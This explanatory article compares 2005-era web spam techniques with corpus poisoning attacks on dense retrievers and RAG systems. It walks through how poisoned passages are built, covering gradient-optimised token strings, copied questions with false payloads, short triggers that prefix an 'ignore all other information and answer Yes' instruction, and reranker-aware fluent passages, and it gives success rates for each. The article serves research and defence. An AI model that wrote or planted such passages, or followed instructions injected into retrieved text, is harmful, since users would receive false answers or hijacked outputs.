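# Do Web Spam Detectors Catch Poisoned Passages in Retrieval Corpora?

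## How does ranking by embeddings differ from ranking by words and links?

Web spam means making a web page rank higher in a search engine's results than it deserves. Corpus poisoning is a newer, related attack in which someone plants text in a collection that an AI system searches, so that the system retrieves it and repeats a false claim or follows a hidden instruction. Search companies and university researchers spent the 2000s building web spam detectors, which caught many such pages. Whether the same methods can catch planted text depends on how the system ranks text, since spammers leave traces mostly in the features that raise a page's rank. Search engines in 2005 ranked pages by words and links. Many systems today instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

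### Words and links

*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) describes ranking as a combination of two scores, relevance and importance. Relevance measures how well a page's text matches a query. Importance measures how popular the page is on the web as a whole, regardless of the query.

For relevance, search engines used some version of a formula called TFIDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency). The term frequency TF(t) is the share of a text's words that are the word t. The inverse document frequency IDF(t) is high for words that few documents contain. The score of a page p for a query q adds up the products for every word that occurs in both:

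TFIDF(p, q) = Σ TF(t) × IDF(t)

Suppose "apple" appears 6 times in a page of 30 words, and 4 of the 40 documents in the collection contain it. Then its term frequency (TF) is 6/30 = 0.2, its inverse document frequency (IDF) is 40/4 = 10, and the word adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the page's score. (Many systems use the logarithm of 40/4 instead.) A spammer who types "apple" six more times raises TF to 12/36 and the word's contribution to about 3.3. A word that is missing from the page adds nothing, even if the page is full of synonyms for it.

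Engines computed such scores for several parts of a page, including the title, the body, the web address and the text of links pointing to the page, and gave these parts different weights. They also limited how much a page could gain by repeating a word. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) describes the Google prototype, in which the credit for a repeated word rises at first and then levels off. BM25, the word-matching formula that researchers still use as a baseline, limits repetition in a similar way and also adjusts for the length of the text.

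Importance came from links. The best-known measure is PageRank, which Brin and Page built into their prototype. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write it as follows:

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum runs over every page q that links to p. ω(q) is the number of links going out of q, so a page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. N is the number of pages on the web, and the last part of the formula is the same small amount for every page. The damping factor α, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85, controls the balance between the two parts. Boldi, Vigna and Santini explain α in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor* with a surfer who at each step clicks a random link with probability α and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page has a high PageRank if the surfer reaches it often.

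Gyöngyi and colleagues draw a web of four pages, in which page 1 links to page 2, page 2 links to page 3, and page 3 links both back to page 2 and on to page 4. With α at 0.85, the formula gives page 1 only the fixed amount, about 0.04, because nothing links to it. Page 2 gets 0.13, page 3 gets 0.15 and page 4 gets 0.10. Page 3 scores highest with a single incoming link because that link carries all of page 2's score. Page 2 has two incoming links, but one comes from the low-scoring page 1 and the other carries only half of page 3's score.

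A spammer can put any words on his own page. To raise its PageRank, he needs links from other pages, so he has to build those pages or place links on someone else's.

### Embeddings

Word matching fails when a question and its answer use different words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage that calls Sauron a villain. A word-based system cannot connect "bad guy" with "villain". The paper's system, DPR, is a dense retriever, which ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's embedding. A passage here is a short piece of text that the system stores and retrieves as one unit, and the corpus is the whole collection of passages.

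DPR has two neural networks, called encoders. One turns a question into 768 numbers and the other does the same for a passage. Training uses questions paired with passages that answer them, and adjusts both encoders until a question scores higher with its own passage than with other passages.

Two numbers are enough to show the mechanism. Let the first stand for mechanical trouble and the second for public events. (No single number in a real embedding has so tidy a meaning.) The query "car will not start" gets the embedding (4, 1). Passage A, "A dead battery keeps many vehicles off the road", gets (5, 1). Passage B, "The car show will start at noon", gets (2, 5). TFIDF gives A a score of zero, because A shares no word with the query, and B wins with three shared words. A dense retriever typically uses the dot product, which multiplies the numbers pairwise and adds the results:

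- Passage A: 4 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 21
- Passage B: 4 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 13

So A ranks first.

Cosine similarity is the other common measure. It divides the dot product by the lengths of the two embeddings, treated as arrows from the origin, so that only the angle between them counts. A scores 0.999 and B scores 0.59. The two measures can disagree. A passage about a weekend of live music and vintage lorries, with the embedding (4, 8), has a dot product of 24 with the query and beats A because its numbers are large, although its cosine is only 0.65. Karpukhin and colleagues found that the choice of measure made little difference to accuracy. It may matter more to an attacker, who can raise a plain dot product by making the passage's arrow longer as well as by improving its direction, as far as the encoder allows.

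The system computes the embeddings of all passages in advance. When a query arrives, it computes only the query's embedding and looks up the k nearest passages, a step known as top-k retrieval. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, DPR's top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, by 68.8% to 63.2%, where annotators wrote their questions with the passage in front of them and so reused many of its words.

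In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from the passages that the retriever found. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their system joined each retrieved passage to the question and had a language model write the answer from both. They also showed that swapping the collection updates the system's knowledge without retraining. An attacker who can add to the collection can exploit the same property.

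The encoders have changed since 2020. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* that retrievers built on large language models now lead the main benchmarks and are harder to poison than older retrievers when the attacker knows the model's parameters. Most published work on poisoning concerns the older retrievers.

### What a dense retriever leaves out

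A TFIDF score is a sum with one term per word, so anyone can see how much "apple" contributed. An encoder combines all the words of a passage before it outputs an embedding, so repeating a word may raise the passage's similarity to a query, lower it or barely change it. A detector can still count the words in the text, but a high count doesn't necessarily improve the passage's ranking.

A pure dense retriever also has no importance score. It scores a passage using only the query and the passage's text, so a paragraph gets the same score whether it comes from an encyclopedia or a website registered last week. If the retriever uses the dot product, the closest thing to a query-independent score is the length of the passage's embedding. That length depends on the passage's wording, which the attacker writes, whereas PageRank depends on links from other pages.

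The unit of retrieval also differs. Karpukhin and colleagues removed tables, infoboxes and lists from the English Wikipedia and split the remaining text into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. *Dense Hierarchical Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) argues that such passages often carry only partial and sometimes biased context. Splitting pages also removes information useful for spam detection. A detector in 2005 could examine a whole page, with its title, layout and links. A passage index keeps none of this unless the operator stores it separately, and a poisoned passage may be one paragraph in an otherwise honest article.

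### Hybrid search

Few large systems rely on embeddings alone. Karpukhin and colleagues tried a hybrid that pooled the 2,000 best passages by BM25 and the 2,000 best by DPR, then ranked them by the BM25 score plus 1.1 times the dot product. The hybrid scored 71.5% on SQuAD, compared with 63.2% for DPR alone, but about two points lower than DPR on Natural Questions. Many systems also add a second stage. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes the usual pipeline, in which a fast retriever picks a small set of candidates and a slower model that reads the query and document together ranks them.

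Links still affect ranking when the retriever is a web search engine. In many chatbots that answer from the web, the engine selects pages, partly by their links, and a language model reads those pages. Google is the best-documented case because of the US government's antitrust suit. One exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), records that PageRank still feeds into Google's measures of page quality. It also describes RankEmbed, a signal that compares query and document embeddings by dot product. RankEmbed is very fast and does well on common queries but can do poorly on rare ones.

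Some AI products built on a search engine don't use its full ranking. According to the same notes, the Gemini app and Google's cloud platform Vertex AI use a separate product called FastSearch for RAG. The suit led to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). According to a passage from the case quoted by Search Engine Land, FastSearch builds on RankEmbed signals, retrieves fewer documents than ordinary Search and returns lower-quality results. One search specialist, cited by Search Engine Journal, believes that links play no part in FastSearch and that it probably skips some spam signals too. The court made no such finding, but the specialist's view leaves open how much link evidence affects Gemini's answers.

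### Corpus poisoning and the attacker

The usual definition of corpus poisoning comes from *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023). The attacker adds a small set of passages to a much larger corpus so that the retriever returns at least one of them among its top k results for many queries. The attacker doesn't change the retriever, which distinguishes corpus poisoning from attacks on a model's training data.

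When a language model reads the search results, a poisoned passage must meet two conditions, which *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The passage must reach the top k results, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. The payload is the part of the passage that serves the generation condition by carrying the false claim or instruction. The two conditions can conflict. For example, a passage that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but carries no payload.

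Studies differ in what they let the attacker know. In a white-box attack, he has the retriever's parameters and can calculate which changes of wording will raise a passage's similarity to a query. This can happen in practice because many operators use public retrievers. Zou and colleagues mention Nvidia's ChatRTX, whose default retriever anyone can download. In a black-box attack, he lacks the parameters, but the term covers different situations. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes an attacker who sends the system many queries, collects the ranked results and uses them to train an imitation of the retriever, which he then attacks instead. The black-box attacker of Zou and colleagues cannot query the retriever at all. In both their white-box and black-box settings, he can neither read the corpus nor query the language model. The attacker's knowledge of the queries also matters. *Reproducing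 HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that Zhong and colleagues assume he has a complete set of training queries, though they test on queries he has not seen.

The attacker also needs a way to add text to the corpus, such as editing Wikipedia, putting up a website, posting on a forum or, for an insider, adding a file to a company's document store. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The attacks need a much smaller share. Zhong and colleagues inject at most 500 passages, under 0.02% of the corpus. Zou and colleagues add five passages per target question to a corpus of 2,681,468, and *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one per query.

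Studies usually report results as an attack success rate, which is generally the share of targeted questions on which the attack succeeds. They define success differently, so their figures are not comparable. Zhong and colleagues count a query as a success if at least one planted passage appears in the top k, with k set to 20 in their main results. Zou and colleagues, whose default k is 5, count a question as a success if the attacker's chosen answer appears anywhere in the model's output. In their survey, Liu and colleagues define the rate as the percentage of target documents that moved up the ranking for their query.

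These definitions can give very different success rates for the same attack. Zou and colleagues tested Zhong and colleagues' attack on Natural Questions, planting five passages per question. These passages took nearly all of the top five places, which is almost complete success under the first definition. But the language model gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of the questions, because the passages were strings of gibberish with no payload.

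## What kinds of web spam did the 2005 taxonomy distinguish?

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, two computer scientists at Stanford, compiled their taxonomy by working with experts at a large, unnamed search engine company and by examining spam pages themselves. They define spamming as any deliberate action meant to give a page "unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance", given the page's true value. In one of their examples, a major search engine ranked a sham dictionary site second for the query "Kaiser pharmacy". The site repeated a few lines of definitions across thousands of pages, each linking to dozens of others.

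This definition is broader than the one many people in search engine optimization used. Some optimizers, consultants who help sites rank higher, counted a trick as spam only if it made a page match queries unrelated to its topic. They considered it ethical to inflate the importance of an on-topic page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call this spam too, unless the page itself improves.

The definition also requires someone to judge a page's worth and its author's intentions. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe a cluster of sites that link to each other repeatedly. The owners may have a real relationship or may only want to rank higher, and the links look the same either way.

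The taxonomy has two main branches, boosting and hiding. Boosting techniques raise a page's relevance score, through term spam, or its importance score, through link spam. Hiding techniques don't affect the scores, but they keep visitors and the search company's editors from noticing the boosting. Spammers needed both because text written for a ranking formula often looks absurd to a person.

### Term spam

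Term spam consists of words placed on a page to make it look relevant to queries it does not deserve to match. Spammers attacked five fields, the parts of a page that search engines scored separately:

- The body, or main text. Body spam was among the simplest and most popular techniques, and almost as old as search engines.
- The title, to which engines usually gave extra weight.
- Meta tags, which are descriptions in the page's code that visitors do not see. A typical spammed tag read "buy, cheap, cameras, lens, accessories, nikon, canon". Spammers abused these tags so heavily that engines gave them little weight or ignored them.
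- Anchor text, the clickable words of a link. Engines also credited these words to the page at the other end of the link, so a spammer could write "free, great deals, cheap" on one page to raise another.
- The web address, which some engines split into words. One camera spammer used addresses that began with strings such as "buy-canon-rebel-20d-lens-case". Some spammers set up a name server that accepted any host name within their domain, which let them invent such addresses freely.

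Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also sort term spam by how the spammer chooses the words. They start from the TFIDF formula. A spammer has little control over how rare a word is in the collection, so he can either repeat a few words to score highly on a few queries, or include many different words to get some score on many queries.

Repetition serves the first goal. Google still forbids it, calling it keyword stuffing, and gives the example of a four-sentence paragraph that uses "app store credit" or a variant in every sentence. Such a page can rank well in searches for free credit, but the repetition doesn't make it more likely to match other searches.

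Dumping serves the second goal. The spammer adds many unrelated words to a page, sometimes an entire dictionary. This works on queries with rare words, because few other pages contain them. Suppose a page lists 50,000 different words once each. Every word has a term frequency of 1/50,000, so the page ranks below thousands of others for a common topic. But if only three other pages in the collection contain an obscure word, the spam page will be among the top four results for it.

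Weaving means copying a real text, such as a news article, and inserting spam words at random positions. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina give an example of what a travel spammer might do to a maxim about tact, which begins "Remember not only airfare to say the right plane tickets thing". Weaving works when few pages exist on the copied text's topic. The copied text also dilutes repeated spam words, which can get them past a filter that looks for plain repetition.

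In phrase stitching, the spammer joins sentences or parts of sentences from different sources. This quickly produces a lot of text, which may match queries on the topic of any of the sources. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, stitched together from their own paper, includes the words "methods through which one seeks relies on the identification". Each fragment is normal English, and the errors occur where the fragments join.

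### Link spam

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina discuss two ways of scoring pages by links, PageRank and HITS. HITS gives each page a hub score, which is high if the page links to many important pages, and an authority score, which is high if many good hubs link to it.

A spammer can raise a hub score without anyone's help by linking to well-known sites such as CNN or MIT. The most common method was to copy a web directory such as the DMOZ Open Directory, which listed sites by topic and so supplied a huge number of links to respectable sites. When Gyöngyi and colleagues ranked sites by a score based on outgoing links, many of the top sites were such copies.

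Authority scores such as PageRank depend on incoming links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina divide web pages into three kinds by what a spammer can do with them. He cannot edit inaccessible pages. Accessible pages belong to other people, but he can add content to them, such as a comment. To keep the model simple, the two assume he can place at most one link on each accessible page. He fully controls his own pages, although each costs him money for registration and hosting.

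A spam farm is a group of a spammer's own pages, linked to raise the ranking of a target page. In the most effective arrangement, all own and accessible pages link to the target, and the target links back to the own pages. Farms had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier, but by 2005 cheaper domains and hosting had made them very common. Several spammers could also form a link exchange by linking to each other's sites.

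On accessible pages, spammers left links in blog comments, message boards, guest books and wikis. A sample comment reads "Nice story. Read about my Las Vegas casino trip." The words "Las Vegas casino" link to a gambling site, so the comment is both link spam and anchor text spam. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel, writing in AIRWeb's *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (2005), which also contains the taxonomy, explain that blogs appeal to spammers because a simple program can post to them at random. Many blogs also rank well because they change often and link to each other densely. They add that the spammer can use any words in the comment, since only a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages, needs to follow the link.

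Spammers also submitted links to web directories, whose editors did not always check submissions strictly. These links were valuable because directories tended to have high PageRank and hub scores.

Links from inaccessible pages are harder to get because only the pages' owners can place them. One method is a honey pot, a set of pages that offers something useful, such as a copy of Unix documentation, and also contains hidden links to the spammer's target. People link to the documentation, and part of the score from those links passes to the target. Another method is to buy an expired domain name. Other sites often still link to the previous owner's pages, and the new owner inherits the importance those links carry. A draft by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina dated March 2004 included neither expired domains nor blog comments.

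### Hiding

The simplest hiding technique makes text invisible, for instance by putting white words on a white background. A crawler still indexes the words because it reads the page's code. Spammers also hid links behind transparent images one pixel wide and used scripts to hide other elements.

In cloaking, the spammer's server sends one page to crawlers and a different one to people. The server can recognise a crawler by checking its network address against the spammer's list of addresses that search engines use, or by the name the crawler gives in its request. The search engine then indexes the spammed page, while visitors see a version without the spam.

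Redirection gives crawlers and visitors the same page but sends visitors to another address as soon as it loads. The simple method uses a refresh tag with the delay set to zero, which a search engine can find easily. More careful spammers put the redirect in a script, because crawlers of the time did not run scripts.

Cloaking and redirection both have honest uses, which makes them harder to police. In the same AIRWeb volume, Wu and Davison tested 47,170 pages from Google's top 200 results for popular queries. They downloaded each page four times, twice as an ordinary browser and twice identifying themselves as Google's crawler. To avoid flagging news pages that had changed between visits, they counted only words that appeared in both browser copies and neither crawler copy, or the reverse. They classed a page as cloaked if it had more than eight such words, and about 9% of pages did.

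Wu and Davison checked 100 cloaked pages by hand. Of these, 33 seemed to manipulate rankings and 35 were acceptable, for example because the server only removed advertisements from the crawler's copy. They could not decide about the other 32, some of which showed the crawler the full text but showed people a login page. If the sample was typical, about 3% of these top results used cloaking to manipulate their rank. The true share may be higher, because they could not detect servers that recognised crawlers by network address.

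### Later additions

Some later summaries include spam based on user behaviour, which is not in the 2005 paper. Spirin and Han's *Survey on Web Spam Detection* describes click spam, in which spammers submit queries and click on their own pages in the results, because search engines treat clicks as evidence that a result is good. The survey also puts detectors that use clicks and other behaviour data in a separate group.

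Most of the original techniques appear to be still in use, since Google's current spam policies list keyword stuffing, stitched content, link exchanges, comment spam, expired domains, hidden text, cloaking and deceptive redirects. In May 2026 Google clarified that the policies also apply to AI-generated answers in its search engine, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

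### How much of the web was spam

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina found only three published counts of web spam. *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, by Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, gave two counts of spam pages, and a paper by Gyöngyi and colleagues gave one of spam sites. People judged a sample by hand for each count.

| Crawl | Size | Sample judged | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2002 | 429 million pages | 535 pages | 37 (6.9%) |
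| November 2002 to February 2003 | 150 million pages | 751 pages | 61 (8.1%) |
| August 2003 | 31 million sites | 748 sites | 135 (18%) |

The two page counts are close, given that the 8.1% figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina offer four possible reasons for the wider differences. Spam may have increased between the crawls, and the crawlers chose pages in different ways. Spam sites may have more or fewer pages than other sites, which would make the share of sites that are spam differ from the share of pages. People also disagree about what counts as spam. Fetterly and colleagues count only pages that exist solely to mislead search engines, so a useful page with some purchased links would be spam under the taxonomy's definition but not under theirs.

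The sampling probably matters as well. Gyöngyi and colleagues sorted all sites by PageRank, cut the list into 20 groups that each held 5% of the total score, and drew 50 sites from each group, because a random sample would have consisted mostly of tiny, obscure sites. The top group had only 86 sites and the bottom one had 5 million, so a site's chance of selection was better than even at the top and one in 100,000 at the bottom. They dropped 252 of the 1,000 sites drawn, mainly because these were empty, no longer existed or were impossible to classify. Spam made up 13.5% of the full 1,000. The 18% figure therefore comes from a sample weighted towards prominent sites, and the share among all 31 million could be quite different.

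The grouping did show that spam sites could rank near the top. The second group contained the 665 sites ranked just below the top 86, and almost 20% of the usable sites sampled from it were spam. The share peaked at about half in the ninth and tenth groups, and Gyöngyi and colleagues took those groups to be as high as an average spammer could push a site.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina conclude that 10–15% of the web's content was probably spam. They give no calculation for this range, and both page counts fall below it. A later count falls within it. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages Through Content Analysis*, by Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 13.8% of the 17,168 judged pages were spam. Nobody had published figures on how common each technique was. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina mention a suspicion that nearly all spammers used link spam, usually together with anchor text spam, but they had no data to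 confirm it.

### Two routes to a defence

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's first proposal is to deal with each spam technique separately, which a search engine can do in three ways. It can identify pages that use the technique and stop indexing them. It can prevent the technique from working, for example by having its crawler pose as an ordinary browser so that a cloaking server cannot recognize it and send it a different page. Or it can counterbalance the effect by using a ranking formula that the technique does not affect much.

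Early in 2005, several search engines adopted a preventive measure against comment spam. Blog software could add a "nofollow" label to links in comments, and the engines would give those links no credit. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel report in the AIRWeb volume that many bloggers did not intend to use the label, partly because it also took credit away from legitimate links. Yahoo had announced the label on its search blog, but the blog did not yet use it.

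The second route is to look for features that all spam pages share, whatever techniques produced them. The taxonomy's example is that reputable pages seldom link to spam. A search engine can therefore start from pages it trusts and follow their links to find other good ones, as the TrustRank algorithm does. This method ignores the words on the page, so switching from repetition to weaving doesn't help a spammer. He can still benefit by getting reputable sites to link to him, either by posting links in their comments or by setting up honey pots.

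## How is a poisoned passage made, and which kind of web spam does it resemble?

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems, sorts them by the harm they do: wrong answers, unfair answers or leaks of private text. Detecting planted passages also requires knowing how the attacker produced the text, because that determines what traces it carries. The payload is usually ordinary prose, and attacks differ more in how they get it retrieved. The attacker may add a string of meaningless tokens, a copy of the user's question or a few odd words to the payload, or may write the payload so well that it needs no addition.

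### Token strings close to many queries

Zhong and colleagues started this line of work in 2023. They look for a passage whose embedding has the highest possible average dot product with those of a set of training queries. The attack begins with a random passage from the corpus. At each of 5,000 steps, it picks one of the passage's 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the retriever's parameters to estimate which replacement would raise the average most. To cover more topics, the attacker groups queries with similar embeddings and makes one passage per group.

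Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, was the most vulnerable. On Natural Questions, one planted passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of the test queries. Planting 50, about 0.002% of the corpus, raised this to 99.4%. DPR and ANCE, which were trained on labelled pairs, were less vulnerable. Fifty passages succeeded on 18.8% of queries against DPR and 34.3% against ANCE. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded on at least half of the queries against every retriever tested.

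The strings also worked in collections they were not optimised for. Fifty passages optimised on Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of the questions in a financial corpus. But they hardly worked on other retrievers. Success was below 0.5% even between Contriever and a further-trained version of it. The attacker therefore has to know which retriever the system uses.

The finished text is obviously unnatural. Li and colleagues repeated the attack on newer retrievers, and their printed excerpts mix fragments such as "raham-map", "MarIES" and "continent" with bits of Chinese, Turkish and German. Adding a readable payload weakens the attack. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the start of each passage as a slogan about government poisoning by chemtrails and optimised only the rest, success against Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

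### A copy of the question

PoisonedRAG, the attack by Zou and colleagues, builds a passage from two parts. The attacker first asks a language model to write the payload, about 30 words that support a false answer. The attacker then gives a model the payload as its only context, and requests a new version if the model doesn't repeat the false answer. On Natural Questions, producing a
 working payload took fewer than two requests on average. One sample payload is a false report that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI. Finally, the attacker puts the target question in front of the payload, because no text is more similar to a question than the question itself.

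Google's PaLM 2 model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions when the attacker added five passages per question (about 0.0002% of the corpus). The figure was 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and 91% on MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. An attacker who knows the retriever's parameters can also adjust the tokens of the copied question, but doing so did not change the 97% success rate on Natural Questions.

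Zou and colleagues also planted the question and the payload separately. Five copies of the question filled the top five search results but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time on Natural Questions. The payload alone succeeded on 69% of questions on Natural Questions, 57% on MS MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. A false statement about the right subject is often similar enough to the question to be retrieved without a copy of it. A filter that removed every copied question would therefore stop only part of the attack. It would also remove legitimate text, because many help pages print a question and then answer it.

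### Short triggers

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, studied payloads unrelated to the user's question. Their standard payload is an instruction to ignore all other information and answer "Yes". On its own, this text never reached the top five results in any of 11 test collections. They then put a trigger of about ten tokens in front of it. To find the trigger, the attacker tries many random combinations of tokens, measures how close each brings the whole text to the query, and keeps sampling near the best ones. The attacker must be able to request embeddings but doesn't need access to the retriever's parameters. A trigger for one query cost $0.21 with OpenAI's model.

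Chang and colleagues planted a single text per query. On seven of the collections, triggers of five to ten tokens put it in the top five results nearly every time. On MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages, the rate passed 80% only when triggers had about 15 tokens. Once retrieved, the text made most of the language models they tested answer "Yes" to nearly every question.

Even shorter triggers can work when the payload is on topic. In a test with false answers to Natural Questions, one passage that began with the full question misled a LLaMA-2 model 58% of the time. A two-token trigger did equally well. Two strange tokens give a detector far less evidence than a whole question or a 50-token string.

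An attacker can also add tokens to someone else's document to make retrievers stop returning it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Someone Hid It!* without knowing the user's query or the retriever. This attack has no counterpart in the 2005 taxonomy, in which spammers only promote pages. Tran and colleagues describe two other attacks, Phantom and AgentPoison, whose passages are retrieved only when a query contains a phrase the attacker chose. An operator who tests the system with ordinary queries would never see these passages.

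### Fluent passages

Most of these attacks were first tested on a retriever alone. Real systems usually also split documents into chunks and pass the retrieved candidates to a second model, called a reranker. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, added both steps and ran PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The share of questions that received the attacker's answer fell from 88% to 13%. Splitting can separate the copied question from the payload. With chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk of a PoisonedRAG document was typically only about a third as similar to the question as the whole document was. Rerankers also give higher scores to passages that clearly answer the question.

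Nie and colleagues propose an attack that accounts for both steps. A language model drafts a passage in a neutral encyclopedic style, and each part of it is meant to mention the subject and support the false answer. The attacker then replaces individual tokens to keep both the retriever's and the reranker's scores high, wherever the chunk boundaries fall. This attack succeeded on 92% of questions in the full pipeline, compared with 14% when they optimised only for the retriever. The extra steps therefore stop most attacks that target only the retriever, but they favour passages that resemble good answers.

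The token replacements may make the draft less fluent. The paper's "coherence" term measures how close each word's embedding is to the query, not whether the text is grammatical. The attacker needs public models of the same general design as the target models.

*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a document the attacker wants to promote. In the paper's example, the document is about the carmaker NIO, and the query asks for the world's best-selling electric vehicle brand, which is Tesla. The attacker queries the system, collects documents that rank well, and attaches one to his own. He then swaps some words for synonyms to bring the combined text closer to the query. Most sentences in the final text come from real documents, but its subject may change abruptly where the two documents meet.

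### How current embedding models fare

Newer retrievers resist strings made for many queries at once. Li and colleagues planted 50 such strings in each corpus and counted the share of unseen queries with at least one of them in the top 20:

| Retriever | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 55.0% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 13.5% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 43.8% |
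| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the retrievers except Contriever and BGE-M3 are built on large language models. Li and colleagues link Contriever's weakness to its use of the dot product, which gives higher scores to embeddings with large norms.

An attacker who targets a single subject does much better. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimising text, includes a test that places ten passages aimed at questions about Harry Potter in the MS MARCO corpus of about 8 million passages. The test used half of the questions to build the ten passages and the other half to test them. The attack had success rates of 72% to 76% against the open model E5 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For E5, it used an existing optimiser called GASLITE.

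Current retrievers offer almost no protection against an attack on a single query. Chang and colleagues tested eight models on a financial collection, including three sizes of Qwen3 and commercial models from OpenAI and Voyage. Their triggers reached the top five results nearly every time on every model, and larger and newer models were no safer. Better retrievers have thus mainly raised the number of passages an attacker needs to cover many questions.

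Keeping the choice of retrieval model secret makes attacks harder, but it is an unreliable defence. In the tests by Li and colleagues, strings made for one retriever succeeded on fewer than 1% of queries against any other. But short triggers sometimes work on other models. Those made with the smallest Qwen3 model worked on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time, while those made with OpenAI's model reached the top five results for 74% of queries on average across the models tested.

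### Comparison with the 2005 taxonomy

Most of these attacks have a rough counterpart in web spam:

| Attack | Closest web spam | Likeness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| String close to many queries | Dumping | One text matches many queries | Needs few words, and not those of the queries |
| Copied question | Repetition | The searcher's own words raise the score | One copy is enough |
| Short trigger | Weaving | A few added words lift a text written for another purpose | The added words may have no link to the query |
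| Attached relevant document | Phrase stitching | Joins real sentences from different sources | The attacker picks the source by its embedding |
| Several passages with one false answer | Spam farm | Many texts support one goal | No links, and no passage raises another's rank |
| Fluent false answer | None | | The passage really is about the question |

The largest difference is that a term spammer had to put a query's words on the page, while someone poisoning a dense retriever's corpus does not, as *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) shows. The method starts with a 256-character line of colons and spaces and changes one character at a time. It keeps a change if the string's similarity to the query rises, and rejects any string that contains a query word of three or more letters.

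Gupta ran this on five retrievers and seven collections. In 32 of the 35 combinations, the strings on average scored higher than the best passage that human judges had marked as relevant. In 28 of them, the typical string ranked first in the whole collection. The strings contained almost no dictionary words, and BM25 ranked them first for only 1.9% of queries. They show that a passage can rank first without containing any query words. The strings carry no payload, however, and the largest collection had 57,600 documents, so the result may be weaker in a corpus of millions.

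Zhong and colleagues also used their method to attack BM25. It produced keyword stuffing, such as the word "what" repeated 50 times, and none of these passages reached the top 20 for any query. The strings they made for Contriever also failed completely against BM25. The attack's passages therefore look like web spam from 2005 when the target ranks by words, and like gibberish when it ranks by embeddings.

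The comparison with dumping holds better in another respect. Questions that the corpus answers badly are the easiest to poison, much as obscure words were the easiest to spam, because there is little competition. Chang and colleagues found that the strength of the honest competition affected their attack, while the size of the collection made no clear difference. They measured that strength by the similarity between the query and the fifth-best honest document, which on MS MARCO averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. On a medical collection where it averaged 0.64, the attack never failed.

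On many models, a trigger still works when its tokens are scattered through a text, as spammers scattered spam words in weaving. When Chang and colleagues scattered a trigger's tokens at random through the payload, the text reached the top five more than 80% of the time on several models, and more than 90% on two of them. On OpenAI's model the rate dropped to 6%, apparently because that model is more sensitive to each token's position. But an attacker could optimise the tokens for their scattered positions.

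A spam farm is a looser match, because each poisoned passage gets its own score and gains nothing from the others until the language model reads several that agree. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, PoisonedRAG works only if the poisoned passages outnumber those with the correct answer among the results. With LLaMA-2 on Natural Questions, five passages per question succeeded 97% of the time in tests by Zou and colleagues, compared with 58% for one passage in tests by Chang and colleagues, although the two set-ups may differ in other ways. *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, describes an attack that works with a single poisoned document, which a detector that looks only for groups of similar passages would miss.

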